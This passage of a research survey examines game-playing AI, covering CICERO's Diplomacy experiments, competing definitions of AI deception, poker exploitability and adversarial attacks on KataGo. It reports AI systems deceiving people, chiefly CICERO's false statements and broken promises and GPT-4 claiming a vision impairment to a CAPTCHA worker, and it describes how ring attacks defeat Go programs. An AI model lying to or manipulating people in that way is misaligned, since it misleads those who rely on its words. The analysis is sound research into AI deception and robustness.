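Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined the question independently in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent either ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games, with 60 games for each type.

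The researchers then estimated how the type of message and the country each copy played affected its number of supply centers at the end.

| Comparison | Extra supply centers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about moves instead of random messages | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Playing France instead of Russia | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |

Messages about moves did best, but even their advantage could be due to chance. The choice of country mattered about 14 times as much. However, the 0.2 figure measures the value of sensible messages over random ones, not over silence. Copies of CICERO may also gain less from persuasion than people would, since they use the same planner and can often predict one another without messages.

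### Games with people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of CICERO, which controlled the remaining countries. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70. The players knew that programs were taking part and had ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, so CICERO could not benefit from secrecy or from turns as short as the league's.

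A copy of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally strong, its copies would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. CICERO also averaged more supply centers than people did with every country, although the gap was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0). These averages are rough, because people played France 14 times but England only five.

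To study the conversations, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating. People also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. A program turned the messages into structured descriptions of moves, which the researchers compared with the orders. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move and did not make it.

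| | Person to person | Person to CICERO | CICERO to person | CICERO to CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that succeeded | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | 2.0% | 5.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Messages the recipient marked as lies | 7.1% | not measured | 14.4% | not measured |
| Messages that led to a broken commitment | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

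People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people almost twice as often as CICERO did. CICERO was also hard to persuade, likely in part because it had already searched for its best orders before anyone made a suggestion.

People lied in 5.3% of their messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes the relative difference look larger. They suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they thought a program would not hold a grudge.

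People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, yet it broke fewer commitments. Their suspicions of each other were also unreliable. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five of those were among the 45 that the senders themselves had marked as lies.

The figures for broken commitments are less reliable than the rest. Experts checked a sample and found that only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and that it missed 29% of the real ones. It also could not detect false promises of alliance, because it looked only for specific moves. CICERO's lower rate therefore does not show that it was more trustworthy.

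People also recognized the program. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, they averaged 0.58 after the first round of moves and 0.81 by the end. Even people playing CICERO for the first time reached 0.77. Programs held most of the seats, so a player who guessed "program" every time would have done fairly well, but the rise during the game suggests people were learning from what they saw. This is consistent with Meta's result, because the league players had not been told to look for a program.

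CICERO's persuasion may have been weak partly because players recognized it as a program. A person who thinks a message comes from a program may ignore good advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bad arguments from that of distrust. CICERO had plenty of opportunities to persuade, since each copy sent about twice as many messages per game as each person.

### Tactics and alliances

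Together, the experiments suggest that CICERO won mainly through its planner's tactics. It beat people who often knew which players were programs, and it was worse at persuading them than they were at persuading one another. Its messages still helped, probably by making it acceptable as an ally, since people are unlikely to cooperate with a player who never answers.

CICERO's design helps explain why its alliances were weaker. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only how messages would affect the current turn's orders, not how they might change a relationship over the rest of the game. A strong human player may help a neighbor now in the hope of a favor three turns later, or tell the truth even when it hurts their position, to make a later promise believable. CICERO could do these things only by accident or because its language model had copied them from people.

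CICERO's intents were also limited to orders, so it could not plan to ask a revealing question, explain its reasons or share a secret to win trust. The researchers considered intents that covered tone or the actions of third parties, but these would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

Later researchers have largely accepted that tactics explain CICERO's success. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites Wongkamjan and colleagues' findings as a reason to think that specialized communication training matters less than people had assumed. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses CICERO's estimates of a position's value to warn people about offers that are "too good to be true".

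None of these published experiments tested a silent CICERO against people. As a step toward such a test, Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed 5 to 10 more games in which CICERO could send people only messages about moves. If it won as often as before, that would be stronger evidence that it did not need its other messages.

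## Did these systems learn to deceive?

People who played against CICERO suspected it of lying more often than they suspected one another. Whether CICERO or any other game program deceived its opponents depends partly on what counts as deception. Four kinds of behavior come up in the debate:

- Bluffs: a player bets on a weak hand with some probability, as part of a mixed strategy.
- Feints and concealment: a player sends troops toward one place before attacking another, or moves pieces so that opponents can't tell what they are.
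- False statements: a player writes something untrue.
- Broken promises: a player agrees to do something and then doesn't. The promise may have been sincere at the time.

Bluffs and feints consist only of moves, while false statements and broken promises need a language or some other way of making agreements.

### Competing definitions

In *AI Deception*, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues define deception broadly, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own, as long as it regularly leaves others with false beliefs as a result of optimizing for something else, such as winning. On this basis they count Pluribus's bluffs, AlphaStar's feints and CICERO's manipulation as deception. They are concerned with risk, so they ask whether people would call the same behavior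 deceptive in a human.

The traditional definition of lying, which they discuss in an appendix, is narrower. A liar says something he believes is false, intending the listener to believe it.

| | Park and colleagues' definition of deception | Traditional definition of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Counts | Doesn't count, because a bet states nothing |
| Feint | Counts | Doesn't count, because a troop movement states nothing |
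| False statement | Counts if it belongs to a pattern | Counts only if the system has beliefs and intentions |
| Broken promise | Counts if it belongs to a pattern | Doesn't count if the promise was sincere |

Other researchers also avoid the question of what a program believes. A 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, takes its definition from studies of animal signaling, where biologists can study a signal's effect on the animal that receives it without knowing what the sender had in mind. Wongkamjan and colleagues define deception as saying something to alter another's belief, but they measure whether players' orders match their words.

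*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al.) identifies suspicious proposals in Diplomacy by their payoffs, using three signs called bait, switch and edge. Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army east and promises to support it. The bait is what Italy expects to gain by sending the army if Austria keeps its promise. With invented figures, that is 0.02 of a win (0.17, against 0.15 if the army stays home). The switch is what Italy loses if it sends the army and Austria attacks instead, here 0.08 (a fall from 0.17 to 0.09). The edge is how much more Austria's attack is worth with the Italian army away, here 0.04 (0.20, against 0.16 with the army at home).

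An honest proposal can show all three signs, because any plan that requires Italy to trust Austria also gives Austria a chance to betray Italy. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on these three figures together with the text of each message. When they tested it on human games, 95% of the messages it flagged as lies were lies.

### Bluffs and feints

Park and colleagues' evidence that Pluribus deceives is a video of one hand, in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the other players folded. Poker players can reply that everyone at the table has agreed to rules that allow such bets. A bluff misleads opponents, but it is not a lie because it makes no claim about the cards.

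An equilibrium bluff doesn't depend on a false belief. In Kuhn poker, a first player who knows exactly how often her opponent bluffs can't profit from knowing it. Pluribus's opponents would have been systematically wrong only if it bluffed more or less often than they expected. That is possible, since they had little time to learn its habits, but we couldn't tell from a single hand.

A program can also learn to bluff without modeling anyone's beliefs. CFR makes a bluff more likely when it would have earned more in earlier rounds. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* calls deception learned by trial and error "model-free" and deception that targets another player's inferences "model-based". Pluribus is not purely model-free, because its search tracks what an outside observer would infer about its hand. But that observer is assumed to know Pluribus's strategy,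 so the calculation protects against a well-informed opponent and doesn't plant a false belief.

The evidence about AlphaStar is weaker. Park and colleagues write that its game data show it sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. Their source is a news article from January 2019, the month DeepMind announced the exhibition matches. They say this skill helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active players, but a later version of the program achieved that ranking.

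AlphaStar's network outputs a series of actions without a written plan. An army that heads for one base and then turns toward another could be a feint, a response to new information, or a pattern the network copied from human games. Researchers could test this by replaying the same position many times and checking whether the turn toward the second base depends on the opponent having moved to defend the first.

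A feint still misleads the opponent, whatever goes on inside the network, but hiding strength is slightly different. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* distinguishes denial, which hides key information, from deception in the stricter sense, which presents misleading information. Ataraxos tended to move its Stratego pieces in ways that made them hard to identify, which is closer to denial.

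### The charges against CICERO

CICERO is the most serious case, because it made statements and promises to people. Diplomacy's rules allow lying, but Meta presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths, and Park and colleagues went through transcripts of its games to check. They found these exchanges:

| CICERO's country | What happened | Park and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|
| France | After agreeing with Germany to invade the North Sea, CICERO told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. It then told Germany they were ready to attack. | Premeditated deception |
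| France | CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. | Betrayal |
| Austria | CICERO attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. | Betrayal |
| Not stated | CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes. Asked where it had been, it wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. | Bald-faced lie |

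The two French examples come from the same game, which CICERO won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues conclude that CICERO was "an expert liar" that systematically betrayed its allies. Their examples prove that CICERO lied and betrayed allies, but not how often, and it sent thousands of messages in the league.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Park and colleagues also quote a post by Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, which said that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". They interpret this as a promise not to attack allies. Their reference list includes more of the post, which adds that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to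 take". Lewis's claim was therefore narrower than that promise, and still allows CICERO to change its plans.

Park and colleagues hold CICERO to a stricter standard, under which an honest player must make commitments sincerely and then keep them. By that standard, a program that keeps changing its plans is dishonest, even if every message is true when sent.

In May 2024, when Park's paper drew press coverage, Meta did not contest the findings about CICERO. The Taipei Times (2024) quoted the company as calling CICERO "purely a research project" and saying it had no plans to use the research in its products.

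### What CICERO's design explains

CICERO's planner kept recalculating its orders, and no part of the program required it to keep a promise. This is enough to explain the demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia, because CICERO could agree to a truce it planned to keep and later find a better plan.

Lewis's narrower claim also has a gap, because CICERO's planner chose orders only for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues used a model that imitates human players to fill in the intended orders for later turns. A promise about next year, or to keep a zone empty indefinitely, therefore reflected what people usually do in such a position rather than a plan to keep the promise.

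Two of the exchanges concern subjects that the planner didn't control. Intents consisted only of orders, so they couldn't make the language model truthful about where CICERO had been or why it had attacked. The explanation to Russia didn't come from the planner's calculations, though it may have happened to be right. The girlfriend story is the clearest false statement of the four, because no change of plan could make it true. People give such excuses, and the model had learned from their messages. Park and colleagues suggest that the story may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, but nobody has shown that the program chose it for that reason.

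The North Sea exchange is the hardest to explain. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't account for it, because CICERO approached England only after agreeing with Germany on the attack. But CICERO could still have dropped the attack when it wrote to England and returned to it afterward. The promise to England was also conditional on a future invasion, so it may not have been tied to the current turn's orders.

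The filter that removes messages contradicting the plan could also have failed. In Meta's test, about 1% of the messages that passed this filter still contradicted the plan. If the league's messages were similar, CICERO would have sent around 50 such messages, or more than one per game. This estimate is rough because it comes from a small test and ignores the other filters. Choosing between these explanations would require a record of CICERO's plan when it sent each message, and the conversation doesn't include one.

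Park and colleagues also misunderstand one of Meta's precautions when they cite CICERO's training on a "truthful" subset of human games as an attempt to make it honest. Meta used that subset only to train the model that labeled messages with intents. The dialogue model learned from the full set of labeled messages, including lies, so CICERO's messages were truthful only as far as the planner controlled them.

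The charges that CICERO broke promises and made false statements therefore remain justified, and its design made both predictable. It certainly withheld information, because the value filter was meant to make it do so. The filter predicts how recipients will react, so CICERO does partly model the people it writes to. *A (Dis-)information Theory* nevertheless gives CICERO as an example of hiding information without an explicit model of the opponent.

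The claim that CICERO engaged in premeditated lying remains unproven, because no step in the program was designed to write messages that contradicted its plan. "Largely honest" fairly describes CICERO's messages about the current turn, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that other players could rely on its promises.

Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had human Diplomacy players mark each message as true or false when they sent it. *Should I Trust You?* counts 842 lies among the 17,289 messages in these games, or 4.9%. Of the lies, 286 were about moves, 28 feigned trust or loyalty, and 27 were false excuses. CICERO has no equivalent figure, because it can't report when it is lying. The nearest measure is Wongkamjan and colleagues' rate of broken commitments, which is too unreliable to settle the question.

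### Agreements and punishment

CICERO broke promises when doing so seemed advantageous. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied what would remove that advantage. They let DeepMind programs trained for no-press Diplomacy sign contracts about the next turn without using natural language.

In one version, two players could agree to peace, which barred each from attacking the other's units or supply centers, or helping anyone else do so. In the other, each player proposed a complete set of orders for both sides, and a contract took effect only if both chose the same proposal. The programs estimated each deal's value by simulating the next turn, and looked for deals close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If one deal raises the players' chances of winning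 by 6 and 1 percentage points and another raises both by 3, the products are 6 and 9, so the second deal is better by this measure.

When contracts were binding, programs that could sign them won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that couldn't. The researchers then let players break contracts and compared several types of player.

| Player | What it does after signing |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps the contract |
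| Simple Deviator | Plays as if it had not signed |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes the other side will keep the contract and chooses whatever does best against that |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but stops making deals with anyone who breaks one |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts, but works against anyone who breaks one |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps its contracts until breaking one pays enough and the others are too weak to retaliate |

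Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Refusing further deals with them reduced their advantage, and punishing them worked better. A Sanctioning Agent normally picks the orders that maximize its own estimated chance of winning, V_self. After a betrayal by another player, it maximizes

V_self − V_betrayer

for the rest of the game. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

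Even an agent that could choose when to betray its partners gained only a small advantage. Kramár and colleagues tuned one such agent, the Learned Deviator, to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept 99.8% of its contracts in the peace version and 99.7% in the other, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than its opponents. In the peace games where it broke a contract, it did so on average at turn 82 of about 101, and it won 53% of those games. The 53% figure exaggerates the value of betrayal, because the program waited until its rivals were weak. Human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their word until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

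Betrayal remained slightly profitable despite punishment, and punishing reduced a player's own chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, so players that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start breaking contracts. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. The league CICERO played in, however, hid usernames during games, so a betrayed player could retaliate only until the game ended.

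Punishment also worked well because the contracts were exact and every player could see a violation on the next turn. A message such as "I'll help you in the fall" is harder to check, so people may punish honest partners or miss betrayals.

### Language models without special training

CICERO needed millions of human messages and a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by contrast, Alex Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game from a written description of the board. They tested more than a dozen models, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, but 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

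The researchers report that promises, scheming and betrayal emerged without special training. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an early account of the project, says the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Nobody trained them on the game, so they must have picked up these tactics from their general training, which includes a great deal of human writing about strategy and deceit.

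In another experiment, the project's researchers compared methods of persuasion in a position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by one method, such as reasoning, apologizing or lying, and ran each method 20 times. Lies and sincere apologies changed other players' attitudes far more often than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness or empathy. All the targets were copies of the same small model, Mistral-Small, so the result may reflect that model's gullibility more than how persuasion works in general. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would choose to lie, since the researchers told Turkey which method to use.

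People also use tactics other than lying. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and sharing information. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centers in the same game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), compared with 0.20 for building rapport and 0.18 for apologizing. These correlations don't prove that the tactics work, because players in strong positions may have more to discuss.

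Li, Ng and colleagues also found that language models negotiate differently from people, and that further training on human games narrows the gap. Lying is not one of the eight tactics, so the comparison covers style but not honesty. Training a model to sound more like a human player could make it more persuasive without making it more truthful.

### Games that require lying

In social-deduction games, some players have a secret role and have to mislead the rest. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors try to kill the crew without being voted out. Llama 3.2, an older open model, played every role. Its impostors rarely told outright lies. They mostly gave vague, noncommittal answers, and did so more under suspicion, but this had no reliable effect on whether they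 won.

The best models of late 2026 are much better at deception. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of *Blood on the Clocktower* between teams of language models. One team is secretly evil, and its leader, the Demon, kills a player each night. Every day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ranked first, about 430 rating points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them.

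In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate privately offered to be sacrificed, because its own power didn't depend on staying alive. The Demon accused that teammate, and the village executed it. A good player then used a power to confirm that the dead player had been evil, which made the Demon look like an honest Investigator. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

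In another game, a member of the evil team stood to become the new Demon if the current one died. In its private reasoning, it noted that the town "wouldn't have any way to know". It joined the call to execute the Demon and proposed that, if the game then continued, the town should execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint would immediately win the game for the evil team. The plan depended on what the others would conclude from the game continuing. This is a much clearer case of model-based deception than a bluff by Pluribus, because the written reasoning refers to what other players can know.

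The ratings measure skill at both lying and detecting lies, because models also play on the good team. Each team consisted of copies of one model, which probably made it easier to coordinate a story. The rules assigned the liars their role, so a high score shows that a model can deceive but doesn't show that it tends to.

### When lying is optional

In ordinary negotiation, players can choose whether to deceive. Park and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Meta researchers trained a program to bargain with people over a set of items. The program learned to feign interest in items it didn't want so that it could give them up later as an apparent concession. Nobody had designed it to do this. In a 2023 test outside games, evaluators asked GPT-4 to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The evaluators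 had given it some hints when it got stuck, but had not suggested lying.

A model that can deceive won't necessarily do so whenever it would help. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, OpenAI's o3 built large armies while staying on good terms with the other players. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back, so they ran the games again without messages. In those games, o3 beat another strong model, Kimi K2, by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when they could negotiate. This is consistent with o3 being reluctant to attack its allies, but the researchers did not test whether the two margins differ by more than chance, and Kimi K2 may have gained more from negotiating.

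In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues separate planned lies from changes of mind by having language models play repeated games. Each model privately records what it intends to do, announces an action to the others, and then acts. If the announcement differs from the recorded intention, the model planned to mislead. If the two match but the action differs, the model made a sincere promise and then changed its mind.

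## What "superhuman" meant in each match

The matches behind the claims of superhuman play differed in who the human opponents were, how long they had to study the program, and whether they knew they were playing against a program. In the two Diplomacy rows, an equal share of the score is 14.3%.

| System | Opponents | Amount of play | Result | Chance to adapt | Knew it was a program | Conditions |
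|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Visitors to its website | 3.5 million hands | +170 mbb per hand | Yes | Yes | Two players, fixed bet sizes |
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 hands | +492 mbb per hand | Up to 3,000 hands each | Yes | Two players, chips reset every hand |
| Libratus | 4 top specialists | 120,000 hands | +147 mbb per hand | 20 days | Yes | Two players, chips reset every hand |
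| Pluribus | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 hands | +48 mbb per hand after correcting for luck | 12 days | Yes | Six players, chips reset every hand |
| AlphaStar | Ranked online players | 90 games | Won 61 | Almost none | No | Limits on the program's speed and view |
| OpenAI Five | OG, the world champions | 2 games | Won both | Almost none | Yes | 17 of 117 heroes, some items banned |
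| DeepNash | Players on Gravon | 50 games | Won 42 | Almost none | No | Full game |
| Diplodocus-High | 62 recruited players | 50 games | 27% average score | Some | Knew one player was a program | No messages |
| CICERO | 82 league players | 40 games | 25.8% average score | Little | No | Five-minute turns, early finish |
| Obscuro | Top-ranked player | 20 games | Won 16 | One night | Yes | Three minutes each, plus two seconds per move |
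| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 20 games | Won 15, lost 1 | Three weeks | Yes | Full game |
| Generals.io program | The two top-rated people | 306 games | Won 221 | Over two months | Unclear | Two-player mode |

The match evidence is strongest for Libratus, Ataraxos and the Generals.io program, because each beat leading players who had weeks to look for its weaknesses. It is weaker for AlphaStar, DeepNash and CICERO, because their opponents did not know they were playing a program.

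A first-place ranking can also depend on the rating formula. Straka and colleagues recalculated the Generals.io ratings from 173,776 ranked games in six ways, and their program came first every time. But the formula that gave the most weight to recent games left an 11% chance that another regular player deserved an equal rating.

### Measuring exploitability

A match measures strength against the people who took part, while exploitability is the most a strategy can lose to any opponent. A strategy can win a match and still be highly exploitable. For example, always playing rock beats opponents who favor scissors but loses every game to anyone who notices and plays paper.

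Exploitability is much easier to calculate than an equilibrium because one side's strategy stays fixed. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always passes at the start, then calls a bet with a king and folds with any other card. For each card he might hold, the second player averages his result over the two cards she could have.

| His card | If he passes | If he bets | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
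| Jack | −1 | −1/2 | Bet |
| Queen | 0 | −1/2 | Pass |
| King | +1 | +1 | Either |

His best choices earn an average of (−1/2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand. In equilibrium he would earn 1/18, so her strategy is exploitable for the difference of 1/9 of a chip per hand. In longer games, the calculation starts from the last decisions and works backward, weighting each hand she might hold by the probability that her strategy would have reached that point with it.

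Johanson and colleagues managed this for limit hold'em, but no-limit hold'em has far too many positions. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response as a substitute. The exploiter can look up the tested program's strategy, so it knows the exact probability that the program holds each of its 1,326 possible hands. Before each action, it assumes that the program may fold immediately but that nobody will bet again after that. Let P be the pot, c the amount needed to call, and b the size of a raise beyond that. If the program would fold with probability f, and the exploiter would beat the remaining hands with probability w, the raise is worth

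f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × (c + b)].

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and the exploiter would win 55% of the time if it checked. Checking is worth 5.5 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 40% of the time, and the exploiter wins 45% of the time when called, betting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 big blinds, so it bets.

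The exploiter plays by the ordinary rules, so on average it cannot win more than a best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound can be loose. For example, a program that always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 per hand against this program when allowed to bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was a slight favorite. When local best response had to wait until the third round to bet, it won 49.

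The no-limit programs that lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand to this method had looked strong in competition. At the 2016 computer poker competition, every match between the top three was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that came second and third, Slumbot and Act1. Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head but was more exploitable, losing about 4,000 mbb per hand compared with Act1's 3,300.

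Most of Slumbot's losses to the exploiter came from card abstraction, which treats different hands as the same. The exploiter did as well using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which Slumbot's strategy almost certainly covered, as it did using 56 bet sizes.

The exploiter can also miss a weakness. It lost 536 mbb per hand to a program that used no card abstraction but covered only a few bet sizes, although a true best response using the same bets would have won 90. When the exploiter could use bet sizes the program didn't cover, it won 2,403. DeepStack's good result against the exploiter therefore doesn't rule out weaknesses either.

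### How many hands it takes

Even a real advantage can be hard to detect, because luck dominates individual poker hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had a no-limit program play a million hands against itself with 100 big blinds per player. The standard deviation of one hand's result was about 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb. Over n hands, the standard error of the average is 13,000/√n. For an average win of 50 mbb per hand to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for significance, a match needs

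n = (1.96 × 13,000 / 50)² ≈ 260,000 hands.

Even then, a player whose true edge is 50 mbb would pass the test only half the time, because the measured average falls below the true one as often as above it. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 raises the chance of passing to 80% but requires about 530,000 hands. Libratus's match covered 120,000 hands in 20 days, so at that pace the four professionals would have needed almost three months.

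By the same arithmetic, Claudico's loss in 2015 was barely significant. The standard error over 80,000 hands would be about 46 mbb, so a margin of 91 mbb is only about two standard errors.

AIVAT, the method Burch and colleagues introduced, removes much of the luck. It starts with a rough estimate of what each situation is worth to the player. Suppose the last shared card has a 25% chance of being a heart, and the player's position is worth an estimated 6 chips if it is and −2 if it isn't. The average before the card appears is zero. If a heart comes and the player wins 10 chips, AIVAT subtracts 6 for the lucky card and records 4. If another card comes, it adds 2. These corrections average zero, so they don't favor either side. If the estimates are bad, AIVAT removes less luck.

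AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the program's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability of each choice. It also averages over the other hands with which the program could have played the same way, so the result depends less on the cards it actually held.

| | Chips counted directly | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per hand, mbb | 13,000 | 4,050 |
| Hands for a 50% chance of detecting a 50 mbb edge | 260,000 | 25,000 |
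| Hands for an 80% chance | 530,000 | 51,000 |

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method worked even better in DeepStack's evaluation.

Pluribus's main result depends on this correction. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, note that Pluribus lost 70 mbb per hand in its match against five professionals, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT changed the estimate to a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. The gap of 118 mbb is about 1.3 times the raw standard error, so ordinary bad luck could have caused it. But Kim and Sandholm could not confirm the win from the published hands because they did not have Pluribus's action probabilities. Their best estimate was a loss of 22 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 75.

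Kim and Sandholm also showed how someone could misuse AIVAT. Its corrections are fair only if researchers choose the value estimates before seeing the results. To demonstrate the problem, the pair tuned the estimates to the Pluribus hands. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With others, they could "prove" that any given player had won or that the same player had lost. They found nothing wrong with the original Pluribus analysis and know of no published study that made this mistake.

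### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Playing more hands against the same opponents would not reveal a weakness that none of them looks for. The best-known example comes from Go, although it has no hidden information. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won more than 97% of their games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

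The attacker trained only against a frozen copy of KataGo. When its search looked ahead to KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. It learned a trick rather than good general play. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is until it is too late to save it.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the three form a cycle. Human experts have learned the attack and can beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it also works on other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

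In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. In the table, "search steps" are the positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo needs about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

| Defense | How it worked | What a new attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from ring positions | Won 56% against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 search steps |
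| Repeated attack and defense | Nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games against the latest attacker | Won 81% at 512 search steps, after less than 5% of the defender's training computation |
| A different type of network | A transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network | Still won with ring attacks |

KataGo's later networks defended well against the original attacker, and the program from the nine rounds was harder to beat when it searched more. But small changes to the ring that people handle easily fooled the defended programs again. One attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps.

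Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never learn to judge a ring of stones. They suggest judging a program by whether it makes losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an attacker that beats it, and whether more search fixes the weakness. Unlike exploitability, these can be tested in a game as large as Go.

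In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). Even the best human player therefore seems to need a large head start against AI in ordinary Go.

In August, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat top programs by playing deliberately foolish, chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) also quotes Ke as saying this would have beaten AlphaGo, which nobody has tested. But his basic claim fits the earlier experiments, and the difference between needing a two-stone head start and giving a nine-stone one shows how widely measures of a program's strength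 can vary.

### StarCraft, Dota and Stratego

The programs for these games probably have similar weaknesses. OpenAI Five had one, since a team that avoided group fights beat it ten times. AlphaStar trained against exploiters, but the Go program went through nine rounds of attack and defense based on much the same idea and was still open to a new attacker. Search gave KataGo some protection, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played without it.

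Hidden information makes an attack harder to carry out. KataGo's attacker could see the whole board and predict the next move, while an opponent of Ataraxos can't see which piece is which or know which of several moves it will choose at random. But randomness protects a program only if its probabilities are close to the right ones. The poker programs also hid their cards and chose at random, and they still lost thousands of mbb per hand to an exploiter that knew their strategies.

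Researchers have general tools for finding a program's weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two of them. ISMCTS-BR combines search and reinforcement learning to train a best response to a given program. MADRID looks for starting situations that a program handles badly, without training an opponent.

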